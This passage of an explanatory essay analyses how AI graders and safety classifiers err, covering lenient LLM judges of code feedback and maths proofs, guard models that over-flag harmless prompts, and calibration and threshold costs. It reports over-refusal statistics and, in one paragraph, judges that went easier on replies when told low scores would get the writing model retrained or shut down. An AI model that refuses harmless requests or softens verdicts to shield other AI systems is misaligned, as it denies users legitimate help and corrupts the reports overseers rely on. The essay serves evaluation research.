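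These results don't fully rule out preference training as a cause. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models may have copied its effects. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate collection of human preferences, which activated the direction less than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data did. This is weak evidence that people's own preferences are not the main source.

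## Models that grade other models' work

To find out whether a new model is better than their current one, developers often have another model grade its answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. Many of these graders pass too much bad work, even though the user usually has no stake in it and so doesn't need comforting.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each program, and the same 14 then labelled every item of feedback "valid" or "invalid". Feedback counted as invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, 5,973 items in all.

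Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, accepting 83.8% of the valid feedback and catching 53.5% of the invalid. Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias", but the name doesn't explain it. A preference for the word "yes" can't be the cause, since the graders chose between "valid" and "invalid". The prompt may have encouraged approval, because it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and its worked example showed a valid item, although it also included a warning that the feedback might be invalid.

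### How a poor grader scores 90%

The labels in this study were clearly imbalanced, since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, 1,000 items would include 925 valid and 75 invalid ones. A hypothetical grader that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback would get about 907 right (888 valid and 19 invalid). A program that always answered "valid" would get 925 right.

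| Grader | % right on valid / invalid | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 100 / 0 | 92.5% | 50% | No rejections |
| Illustrative grader | 96 / 25 | 90.7% | 60.5% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8 / 53.5 | 81.5% | 68.7% | 21% |

Overall accuracy puts the three in the opposite order from balanced accuracy.

Gemini is mostly just stricter than the illustrative grader, although it looks more discerning. Jain and colleagues don't calculate d' or c, but applying the formulas from the first section to these rates gives a d' of about 1.07 for both graders, with a c of −1.21 for the illustrative one and −0.45 for Gemini. The two therefore tell valid feedback from invalid about equally well and differ almost entirely in their thresholds. With its stricter threshold, Gemini rejects about 150 valid items in every 1,000 to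 catch 40 invalid ones.

The lenient threshold also makes some sense. By the formula used earlier for hotel reviews, a grader with this d' makes the fewest errors on this mix when c is about −2.35, which means approving nearly everything. That doesn't help a developer who needs to find the 75 bad items, but it does mean that a stricter threshold would only trade one kind of error for another. The grader's more basic weakness is its d' of about 1.

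### Votes, vetoes and a correction

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each writer's feedback was valid. A single grader's estimate could be off by up to 17.6 percentage points. In that worst case, the grader underestimated the share, putting Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the experts put it at 92.8%.

They first tried a majority vote, which accepted an item if at least eight of the 14 graders did. Voting cancels random errors but not a bias that most voters share, and the majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Missing votes also affected the result, because 9.7% of the graders' labels were absent or unusable and each counted against the item. Repairing most of these labels reduced the largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8.

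A veto that let any four of the 14 graders reject an item worked better. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

The veto still misses more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback are good because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Among 1,000 items, it wrongly rejects about 42 valid ones and wrongly accepts about 52 invalid ones, so its estimate is 93.5% when the true share is 92.5%. If half of a writer's feedback were invalid, the same veto would give an estimate of 82% instead of 50%.

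The third remedy corrects for the graders' errors with an equation:

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Here P is the share of a writer's feedback that a grader accepts, and g is the share that is really valid. TPR (true positive rate) is the grader's accuracy on valid feedback, and TNR (true negative rate) is its accuracy on invalid feedback. Solving for g gives

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

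For the illustrative grader, the denominator is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. If the grader accepts 94.4% of a writer's feedback, then g is 0.194 / 0.21, or 92.4%. If it accepts 95.4%, g is 97.1%. A one-point error in P produces an error of nearly five points in g because all writers' acceptance rates fall within a 21-point range. The grader would accept 75% of the feedback from a writer who was always wrong and 96% from one who was always right. Collot and colleagues described this shrinkage for weak judges.

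For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the denominator is 0.373, so an error of one point becomes 2.7 points. Without correction, Gemini would put a writer at 81% when the true figure was 92.5%. That is a much worse estimate than the illustrative grader's 94.4%, but Gemini is the better grader once the correction is applied.

Jain and colleagues fitted 42 unknowns (the value of g for each of 14 writers and two rates for each of 14 graders) to all 196 pairings of writer and grader together, instead of solving the equation for one grader at a time. They penalised solutions that departed from the human labels. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one writer made the method as good as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

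That last figure makes the method look better than it is. With five writers labelled, only one is left to test, so 1.2 is an average over six single tests, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six results. Guessing that the sixth writer matches the average of the other five would be wrong by 2.3 points on average. Using the graders' verdicts therefore reduced the average error by about one point compared with a guess that ignored them.

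The correction also assumes that a grader's two rates are the same for every writer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found large differences between writers when 15 models checked one another's answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by the weak model Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If the illustrative grader's catch rate fell from 25% to 15% for a strong writer whose feedback is 92.5% valid, the correction would overestimate that share as 96.1%.

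### Missing the fault or forgiving it

A grader may pass bad work because it is lenient or because it doesn't see what is wrong. The graders' votes in Jain and colleagues' study provide some evidence for the second explanation. If each grader independently caught 25% of the invalid items, a majority would reject an invalid item only about 4% of the time. The majority actually rejected 19.2% of them, so the graders tended to catch the same items. All 14 graders missed about a quarter of the invalid feedback. Shared leniency lowers every grader's catch rate but doesn't determine which items get through, so some of the invalid feedback must have looked sound to every model.

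Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this happens because strong models' mistakes are harder to see, even with the same grader and prompt. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, which leaves a tidy solution with a wrong answer. The graders also accepted somewhat more of the strong models' correct solutions, so polished work may make them less demanding.

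Many of these graders solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which also leads them to reject correct work. On hard problems, 39% of their wrong rejections followed a mistake in the grader's own solution.

An earlier study removed most of the need for knowledge. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had 11 language models, all now outdated, grade answers to 400 trivia questions with the accepted answers included in the prompt. To measure leniency, they assumed that a grader judges a share Pc of the answers properly and calls a share P+ of the rest "correct" regardless of what they say. This implies:

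accuracy on correct answers = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

accuracy on incorrect answers = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

| Grader | Pc | P+ | Implied % right on correct / incorrect answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7 / 66.3 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 98.7 / 88.3 | +10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96.0 / 91.0 | +5 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74.1 / 93.9 | −20 |

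Thakur and colleagues concluded that models tend to judge favourably when in doubt, and that small models do this more than large ones. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for grading, was an exception.

The graders' success also depended on the kind of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for the Tudor king Edward VI. It had been given the full answer, so it didn't lack the fact. It seems to have applied a looser standard of completeness than the human graders did. This leniency is of a specific kind, because a general tendency to pass answers would also have let many wrong names through.

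### Flawed steps in difficult proofs

Mathematics lets researchers test graders on harder work whose faults experts can identify. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems, all written by three leading models. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 58% of them correct. Twenty-nine models then graded the same steps.

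The main results give the average A and the harmonic mean F of each grader's two accuracies. The accuracies themselves are A ± √(A² − A × F), which leads to these figures for six of the graders:

| Grader | % right on correct / flawed steps | Gap | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 / 79 | +16 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 / 79 | +10 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95 / 62 | +33 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
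| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 / 44 | +54 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 / 14 | +84 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 / 10 | +88 | 0.9 | −1.7 |

Gemini, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally sensitive to errors, so the large differences in their gaps come mostly from their thresholds. GPT-4.1 and Llama were less sensitive and more inclined to approve. Pandit and colleagues observe that the graders that marked nearly every step correct were generally also weak at solving such problems.

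The experts' labelling widens the gap. They marked a step as flawed if it built on an earlier mistake, even when it followed logically from the step before. A grader that checked only whether each step followed would accept these steps and so look lenient.

Combining the same step verdicts differently can even reverse the gap. If a solution counts as correct only when the grader accepts every step, a single rejection fails the whole solution, whether or not the rejection is justified. By this measure, GPT-5 correctly judged about 86% of the correct solutions and 94% of the flawed ones, so its gap changed from +16 points to −8.

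The gap can't be calculated from some studies. For *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model had written the proof. Since they reviewed only accepted proofs, we can't tell how many sound proofs the grader rejected.

### What a different prompt brings out

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on competition proofs that people had graded. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two large ones, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often.

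Asking models to be strict didn't solve the problem. When a prompt demanded a severe step-by-step check, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27 points at its high reasoning setting. The models had mostly become harsher, as happened when Cheng and colleagues asked models for candour about personal conflicts.

Naik and colleagues then asked whether the small models could find the errors at all. When gpt-oss-120B passed a flawed proof, it had often repeated the faulty reasoning or supplied a missing argument itself. An automated search produced 12 prompts aimed at such failures. One of them has the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led gpt-oss-120B to the actual error. Even the strictest prompt alone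 did so for only 108.

This is good, though imperfect, evidence that the model had much of the ability it needed. The search had tuned the prompts on these same 140 proofs. GPT-5 Mini had identified the error in each proof, and gpt-oss-120B judged in a separate query whether its own response had found that error. The model also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs under individual prompts, so failing every proof that it rejected under any of the 12 prompts would fail many correct ones.

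A second search therefore aimed to balance the two kinds of error. The resulting method calls the model 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls approve it, much like Jain and colleagues' veto. On one set of proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. It reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold alone can't do.

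### When the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took sound solutions to school and competition maths problems and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer, for instance by shuffling the steps or deleting an essential one. Nine reasoning models graded the results from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. For comparison, 195 people graded solutions to the easier problems.

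| Solution | Models: % judged correctly | People: % judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 90.5 or more | 83.1 |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 97.4 or more | 80.3 |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 25.2 to 83.4 | 74.5 |

In the last row, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6%. A general reluctance to fail work can't explain these results, because every model failed nearly all of the solutions with wrong answers. The models also solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, so they didn't lack the mathematical ability.

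Sun and colleagues argue that a right answer biases the grader. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution has the right answer, 20 trucks, but justifies it with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

To test the explanation, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. The models reversed 50–87% of their verdicts. A wrong answer is a good reason to fail a solution, so this alone proves little about the reasoning. But the reversal rates were similar (52–86%) when the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal states at the answer with those from the altered version. The right answer was therefore contributing to the favourable verdict.

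Probes give some evidence that the models failed to detect these flaws, rather than detecting them and accepting the solutions anyway. In gpt-oss-20B, a probe was about 89% accurate at separating sound solutions from flawed ones that the model rejected, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model accepted. The training data partly explains this failure, because its sound and flawed examples also differed in the model's verdict. A fairer test included accepted flawed solutions in the training data, and the probe still scored near chance on them.

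Some of the flaws are also open to dispute. For example, everyone skips some steps in a solution, so whether a missing step counts as a flaw depends on the reader. The models did worst on solutions with a missing step, and people were close to chance on them too.

### Marks instead of verdicts

A choice between "correct" and "incorrect" can hide leniency. *RefGrader* (2025) tested models that marked proofs from 0 to 7. The models tended to give too many marks to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4, often crediting an incomplete outline. Most of these proofs still received less than full marks, so the graders would have looked accurate if they had only had to separate correct proofs from the rest.

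Not every grader is generous overall. The one in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) overscored 10.8% of solutions by more than one mark and underscored 12.2% by more than one mark. Some of the solutions it overscored had all the expected sections and lemmas but rested on a false central claim. The grader was built on OpenAI's o3 and made the most errors on solutions that o3 had written. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) also reports that some smaller graders strongly favoured proofs by certain models, a bias that a single accuracy gap for each grader would not reveal.

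### Problems that contradict themselves

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies how models grade mathematical solutions. It also studies a related failure, in which a model offers a solution to a problem whose conditions contradict each other. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, did this or something similar on 36% of the contradictory problems, and on 70% of those within its competence.

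That exclusion makes it harder to attribute the failures to missing knowledge, because the model was competent to handle the remaining problems. The paper calls the behaviour sycophancy, but a contradictory problem needn't contain any opinion from the user. A model may give an answer because nearly all maths problems have one. The 36% covers only contradictory problems, so it doesn't show how often the model would wrongly object to a sound one.

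The paper also reports that preference training made these failures more common and that steering the model's internal activity reduced them. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the rise in reassurance and similar behaviour came before preference training. Both results can be true because comforting a user and accepting a faulty problem are different behaviours.

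## Safety classifiers

Chatbot companies and online platforms use models to decide which messages to block. A model can miss a harmful message, which may let a threat reach its target, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one, which silences someone who did nothing wrong. A bias towards approval produces misses, but some of the newest systems produce far more false alarms.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

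A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. It reads a policy listing the forbidden kinds of content, then the message, and answers with a label. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn that label into a probability. The calculation keeps only the model's raw scores for the two labels:

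P(unsafe) = e^s(unsafe) / (e^s(unsafe) + e^s(safe))

If "unsafe" scores 3 and "safe" scores 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 88%. The system flags the message when this probability is above a threshold, typically 50%.

Safety classifiers differ in how they reach a verdict. Google's ShieldGemma outputs "Yes" or "No" for whether a message violates the policy, usually with a cut-off of 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through whatever policy a developer gives it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when the rules are subtle, labelled examples are scarce and speed matters less.

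A general model can also classify messages as safe or unsafe if a prompt explains the task, but it hasn't been trained specifically for this. Where a guard model draws the line depends largely on its training examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the share of safe examples led the model to relabel some borderline messages from unsafe to safe. A guard can therefore lean towards "safe" because of its training mix, even if it has no agreement bias.

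The developers used this effect to create the "controversial" label. They trained a strict model and a loose one on different mixes and gave the label to messages on which the two disagreed. (The report says that the strict model saw extra safe examples, which contradicts its own finding and is probably a slip.)

### The same leaning under two questions

Suppose a model misses 25% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones when the question is "Is this acceptable?" As with the dinner guest, the effect of reversing the question, here to "Does this break the policy?", depends on why the model leans towards approval:

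| Cause of the leaning | "Is this acceptable?" | "Does this break the policy?" |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation bias | 25% missed, 5% false alarms | 5% missed, 25% false alarms |
| Leniency | 25% missed, 5% false alarms | 25% missed, 5% false alarms |

The model with affirmation bias looks lax under one wording and oppressive under the other.

Yes-bias would have the same effect, but some prompts rule it out. One in *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) asks whether a message violates the policy but requires an answer that begins with "Safe" or "Unsafe". Asking both whether a message violates the policy and whether it complies is a useful but incomplete check, since Huang found that balanced yes-no wording can hide a bias towards one verdict.

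### Guards and general models on the same test

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guards and general models on about 1,400 items from seven existing test sets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. General models chose between "(A)", flag the content, and "(B)", don't flag it. Guards answered in their own formats and were not tested on the set about everyday morality, because it lies outside their task. The table adds d' and c, calculated from the average error rates. A negative c means the system leans toward answering "safe".

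| System | Type | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 50.2% | 3.8% | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 34.5% | 4.8% | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 16.7% | 18.7% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 10.9% | 13.1% | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | General | 54.1% | 9.8% | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | General | 24.9% | 5.7% | 2.3 | −0.5 |
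| gpt-5.4-mini | General | 19.4% | 9.7% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 8.7% | 18.6% | 2.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 7.5% | 27.2% | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 10.2% | 40.3% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.4 | +1.2 |

By these figures, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B distinguish harmful from harmless content equally well, but one misses nearly three times as much harmful content and the other raises more than three times as many false alarms. WildGuard and Aegis look well balanced, but both were trained on data that overlaps with the test sets named after them.

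ShieldGemma answers "yes" when content violates its policy, so affirmation bias would make it flag too much and can't explain its misses. It may be lenient or prefer the word "no", but its policy also covers only four kinds of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a test set with much broader categories. A safety classifier can miss harm that its policy doesn't cover, just as a model can miss a violation because it lacks the rule about eating with the left hand.

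Part of the general models' leaning comes from the answer letters. Hu swapped the meanings of A and B for four models on three of the test sets. This reversed the main direction of error in four of the 12 combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. Rewording the instructions without changing the letters reversed it in only one combination.

On individual items, some models also seem to react to surface features. Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged a person's description of coming out to their parents, which mentions a sensitive topic but harms nobody. OLMo passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering missed 20.8% of harmful items and flagged 16.5% of harmless ones. Its d' was about 1.8, against 0.4 for the original, so the training made the model much better at telling harmful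 items from harmless ones rather than only moving its threshold.

Llama Guard 4, the successor to Llama Guard 3, also leans towards "safe". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists it as the company's latest safeguard model. In Meta's own test, it caught 69% of harmful replies and flagged 11% of harmless ones, according to the model card, which NVIDIA reproduces. Hugging Face identifies these as the results for English. The catch rate was four points higher than Llama Guard 3's and the false-alarm rate three points lower, so the new model separates harmful replies from harmless ones somewhat better.

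### Harmless messages that sound harmful

Researchers built XSTest in 2023 partly from harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, because cautious chatbots often refused them. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts that only sound harmful, and PHTest is a similar collection.

Some guards still over-flag such prompts. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, compared public guards with one of their own, Polyglot. They report only a combined score, F1, for harmful content. But the prompts from one of their test sets, HarmBench, are all harmful, so every flag on them is correct and the share caught is F1 / (2 − F1). The first column below uses that formula.

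| Guard | HarmBench: harmful missed | PHTest: harmless flagged | OR-Bench, hardest 1,000: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 4.7% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0% | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0% | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Polyglot 4B | 3.3% | 9.8% | 7.2% |

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard caught all of these openly harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless ones in the last column. Llama Guard 4 flagged far fewer harmless requests, but it did worse on English prompts overall, with an average F1 of 75.8 against 89.9 for Qwen3Guard and 86.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

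The 82% and 90% figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, because they come from the thousand hardest prompts in a collection designed to provoke false alarms. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested a version of Llama Guard on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and found that it flagged 2.2% of them, and 1.4% of ordinary requests. False-alarm rates also depend on the guard's policy, since a prompt that is harmless under one policy may be borderline under another. Manohararajah and Thangarasa were presenting a competing product, so an independent replication would be useful.

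Training data may explain some of the false alarms. Qwen3Guard's developers had models write unsafe prompts around words such as "bomb" and "TNT". To stop the guard from reacting to irrelevant words, they paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". That pair teaches a guard that "make" is harmless, but it may also strengthen the link between "bomb" and harm. A safe prompt about clearing old bombs from a field would be harder to classify and more useful in the pair.

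A newer guard called Arbiter flags only 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), so a guard doesn't have to over-flag as often as Qwen3Guard does.

Qwen3Guard's two modes move the line but don't settle where it should be. These are the 4B model's F1 scores on English prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
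| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| Average of all seven sets | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Better mode chosen for each set | 89.3 | 89.3 |

The developers report an average of 89.3, which assumes that a company knows in advance which mode suits its messages. With a single mode, the model averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard. The test sets also use different definitions of harm, as shown by the strict mode doing much better on Aegis and much worse on ToxicChat. An accuracy gap between acceptable and unacceptable messages on either set would therefore partly reflect the difference between the model's definition of harm and the test set's.

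The direction of error depends on the kind of system. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma mostly miss harm on mixed tests. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly over-flag when harmless prompts sound dangerous. In Hu's test of general models, the two commercial models lean towards "safe", while most of the small open models lean towards "unsafe". OLMo is the clearest exception among the small open models.

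### Judging replies

Researchers also use models to judge whether a chatbot's replies are harmful. These models can mistakenly judge the question instead of the reply, an error unrelated to their threshold.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard trained on conventional data judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training set, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first word, so a guard could do well without reading further. As a result, the guard could flag a refusal such as "I can't help with that" because of the request it answered.

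A second round of training, on 106,043 replies built around the guard's own mistakes, cut false alarms on six test sets by 38% and raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6. The guard had learned to use better evidence rather than just to be more permissive.

General models used as judges make related mistakes. *SARSteer*, a 2025 paper on safeguards for models that process speech, compares its safety judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 replies that people considered safe (13.7%) and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). All 43 wrongly flagged replies began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous, so the judge seems to have reacted to the topic.

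GPT-4o-mini erred in the other direction in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). People labeled 100 replies that the model had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They called 112 of the 200 unsafe and agreed with the model on 93%. The 14 disagreements must therefore be 13 unsafe replies that the model called safe and one safe reply that it called unsafe.

In this sample, GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of 112 harmful replies, or about 12%. The real miss rate could be much higher, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. If the model had called 900 of 1,000 replies safe and 13% of those were harmful, it would have missed 117 harmful replies and caught 99.

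*Context Over Content* provides direct evidence of leniency. It gave three judge models the same 1,520 replies but varied one sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. The judges were more lenient when told that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown. Because the replies didn't change, neither missing knowledge nor the wording of a yes-no question can explain the shift. But these judges were told the stakes, so the result doesn't show that leniency is why an ordinary guard model misses unsafe cases.

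### What a score of 99% means

A threshold is only useful if the probabilities behind it mean something. A system is well calibrated if, among all the messages to which it gives a 90% chance of being harmful, about 90% are harmful. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, which compares a system's confidence in its verdicts with its accuracy:

calibration error = average over groups of |share of verdicts that are right − average confidence|

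Each group contains verdicts of similar confidence, and larger groups count for more. If a guard is 95% confident in 1,000 verdicts and gets 800 of them right, the error for that group is 15 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on up to 12 sets of prompts and replies. Most were overconfident and gave many verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even the lowest average errors were large, at 14.4 points for WildGuard on prompts and 11.4 points for MD-Judge on replies. Errors also varied widely between sets. WildGuard's error was 4.4 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation set.

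Hu found overconfidence in all six of the main general models. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a number T fitted on labelled examples:

adjusted log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

The best values of T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for another of the six. A score of 99% becomes 85% with a T of 2.7 and 62% with a T of 9.0. Using the best values reduced the calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original size.

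Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts at a 50% threshold, because scores above 50% stay above it and scores below stay below. It therefore can't correct a bias toward one verdict. Llama 3.1 8B still flags 85% of the harmless items after scaling, but with less confidence.

Another method, contextual calibration, can move messages across the threshold. It works much like the empty-prompt correction that Bhatt and Ivanova tried on yes-no questions. Liu and colleagues found it effective for judging prompts, especially when no labelled examples were available, while temperature scaling worked better for judging replies. Bhatt and Ivanova's version usually overcorrected, so a company should test contextual calibration on its own messages.

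Scores also depend on how common harm is. Suppose a system's scores are well calibrated on a test that is half harmful, and a company uses it on traffic that is 1% harmful. If the harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds need one more adjustment:

odds in real traffic = odds in the test × (0.01 / 0.99)

A score of 85% means the odds of harm are about 5.5 to 1 in the test but only about 1 to 18 in real traffic, which is a probability of 5%. Correcting for overconfidence therefore lowers the original score from 99% to 85%, and correcting for the rarity of harm lowers it further to 5%.

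### A million messages

Suppose a company screens a million messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. The classifier from the wording example catches 75% of the harmful messages and flags 5% of the harmless ones, which gives a d' of 2.32. If the company lowers the threshold for flagging until the false-alarm rate reaches 10%, the classifier catches Φ(2.32 − 1.28), or 85%, of the harmful messages, where 1.28 is the point on the bell curve with 10% of the area above it.

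| Classifier | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Overall accuracy | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 2,500 | 49,500 | 94.8% | 13% |
| 10% false alarms | 1,500 | 99,000 | 90.0% | 8% |
| Always answers "safe" | 10,000 | 0 | 99.0% | No flags |

Approving everything gives the highest accuracy, as it does with the feedback graders. The second setting catches 1,000 more harmful messages than the first but raises 49,500 more false alarms.

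The wording of the question could do as much harm as the threshold. If affirmation bias caused all of the first classifier's leaning, asking "Does this break the policy?" would cut misses from 2,500 to 500 but raise false alarms from 49,500 to 247,500.

A high share of correct flags in a published test may be a poor guide to how often a classifier's flags are right in real traffic. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that more than 99% of its guard's flags were right on one dataset. The guard missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. For all three figures to hold, the dataset must have had about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If 1% of messages were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 10% of the guard's flags would be right.

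False-alarm rates in deployed systems can be far lower than in these tests. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite a month of traffic on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the safety system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, it would refuse about 500 of 990,000 harmless messages. The classifier in the table would have to miss 83% of harmful messages to achieve the same rate. Real traffic is probably easier to classify, because few ordinary messages are borderline. But you can't tell from a low refusal rate alone whether a system distinguishes messages well or simply refuses very little.

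### Setting the threshold from the costs

To choose a threshold, a company has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Call this ratio λ ("lambda"), and let π be the share of messages that are harmful. Hu gives the average cost per message, in units of one false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Suppose each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 10. Over the million messages, the setting with 5% false alarms has a weighted error total of 49,500 + 10 × 2,500 = 74,500, compared with 114,000 for the setting with 10% and 100,000 for flagging nothing. If each miss counts as 100, the totals are 299,500, 249,000 and 1,000,000 respectively, so the setting with 10% false alarms has the lowest total. The two settings have equal totals when a miss counts as 49.5.

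With calibrated probabilities, the same reasoning gives a rule for each message. Let p be the probability that the message is harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of λp, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

The table applies this rule to the classifier with a d' of 2.32.

| A miss is as bad as | Flag when p is above | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
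|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 7,940 | 830 |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 4,320 | 15,700 |
| 50 false alarms | 2.0% | 1,940 | 72,200 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 1,220 | 122,700 |

The usual 50% threshold is therefore right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and the probabilities reflect how rare harm is. The message whose score fell from 99% to 5% should pass if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 50.

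A classifier that looks lenient may be set correctly for a company that strongly wants to avoid false alarms. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the flag does. It wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time if the flag only prompts a human review, but it can take away someone's livelihood if the flag closes their account. Discussions of suicide may justify a lower threshold for flagging than swearing does.

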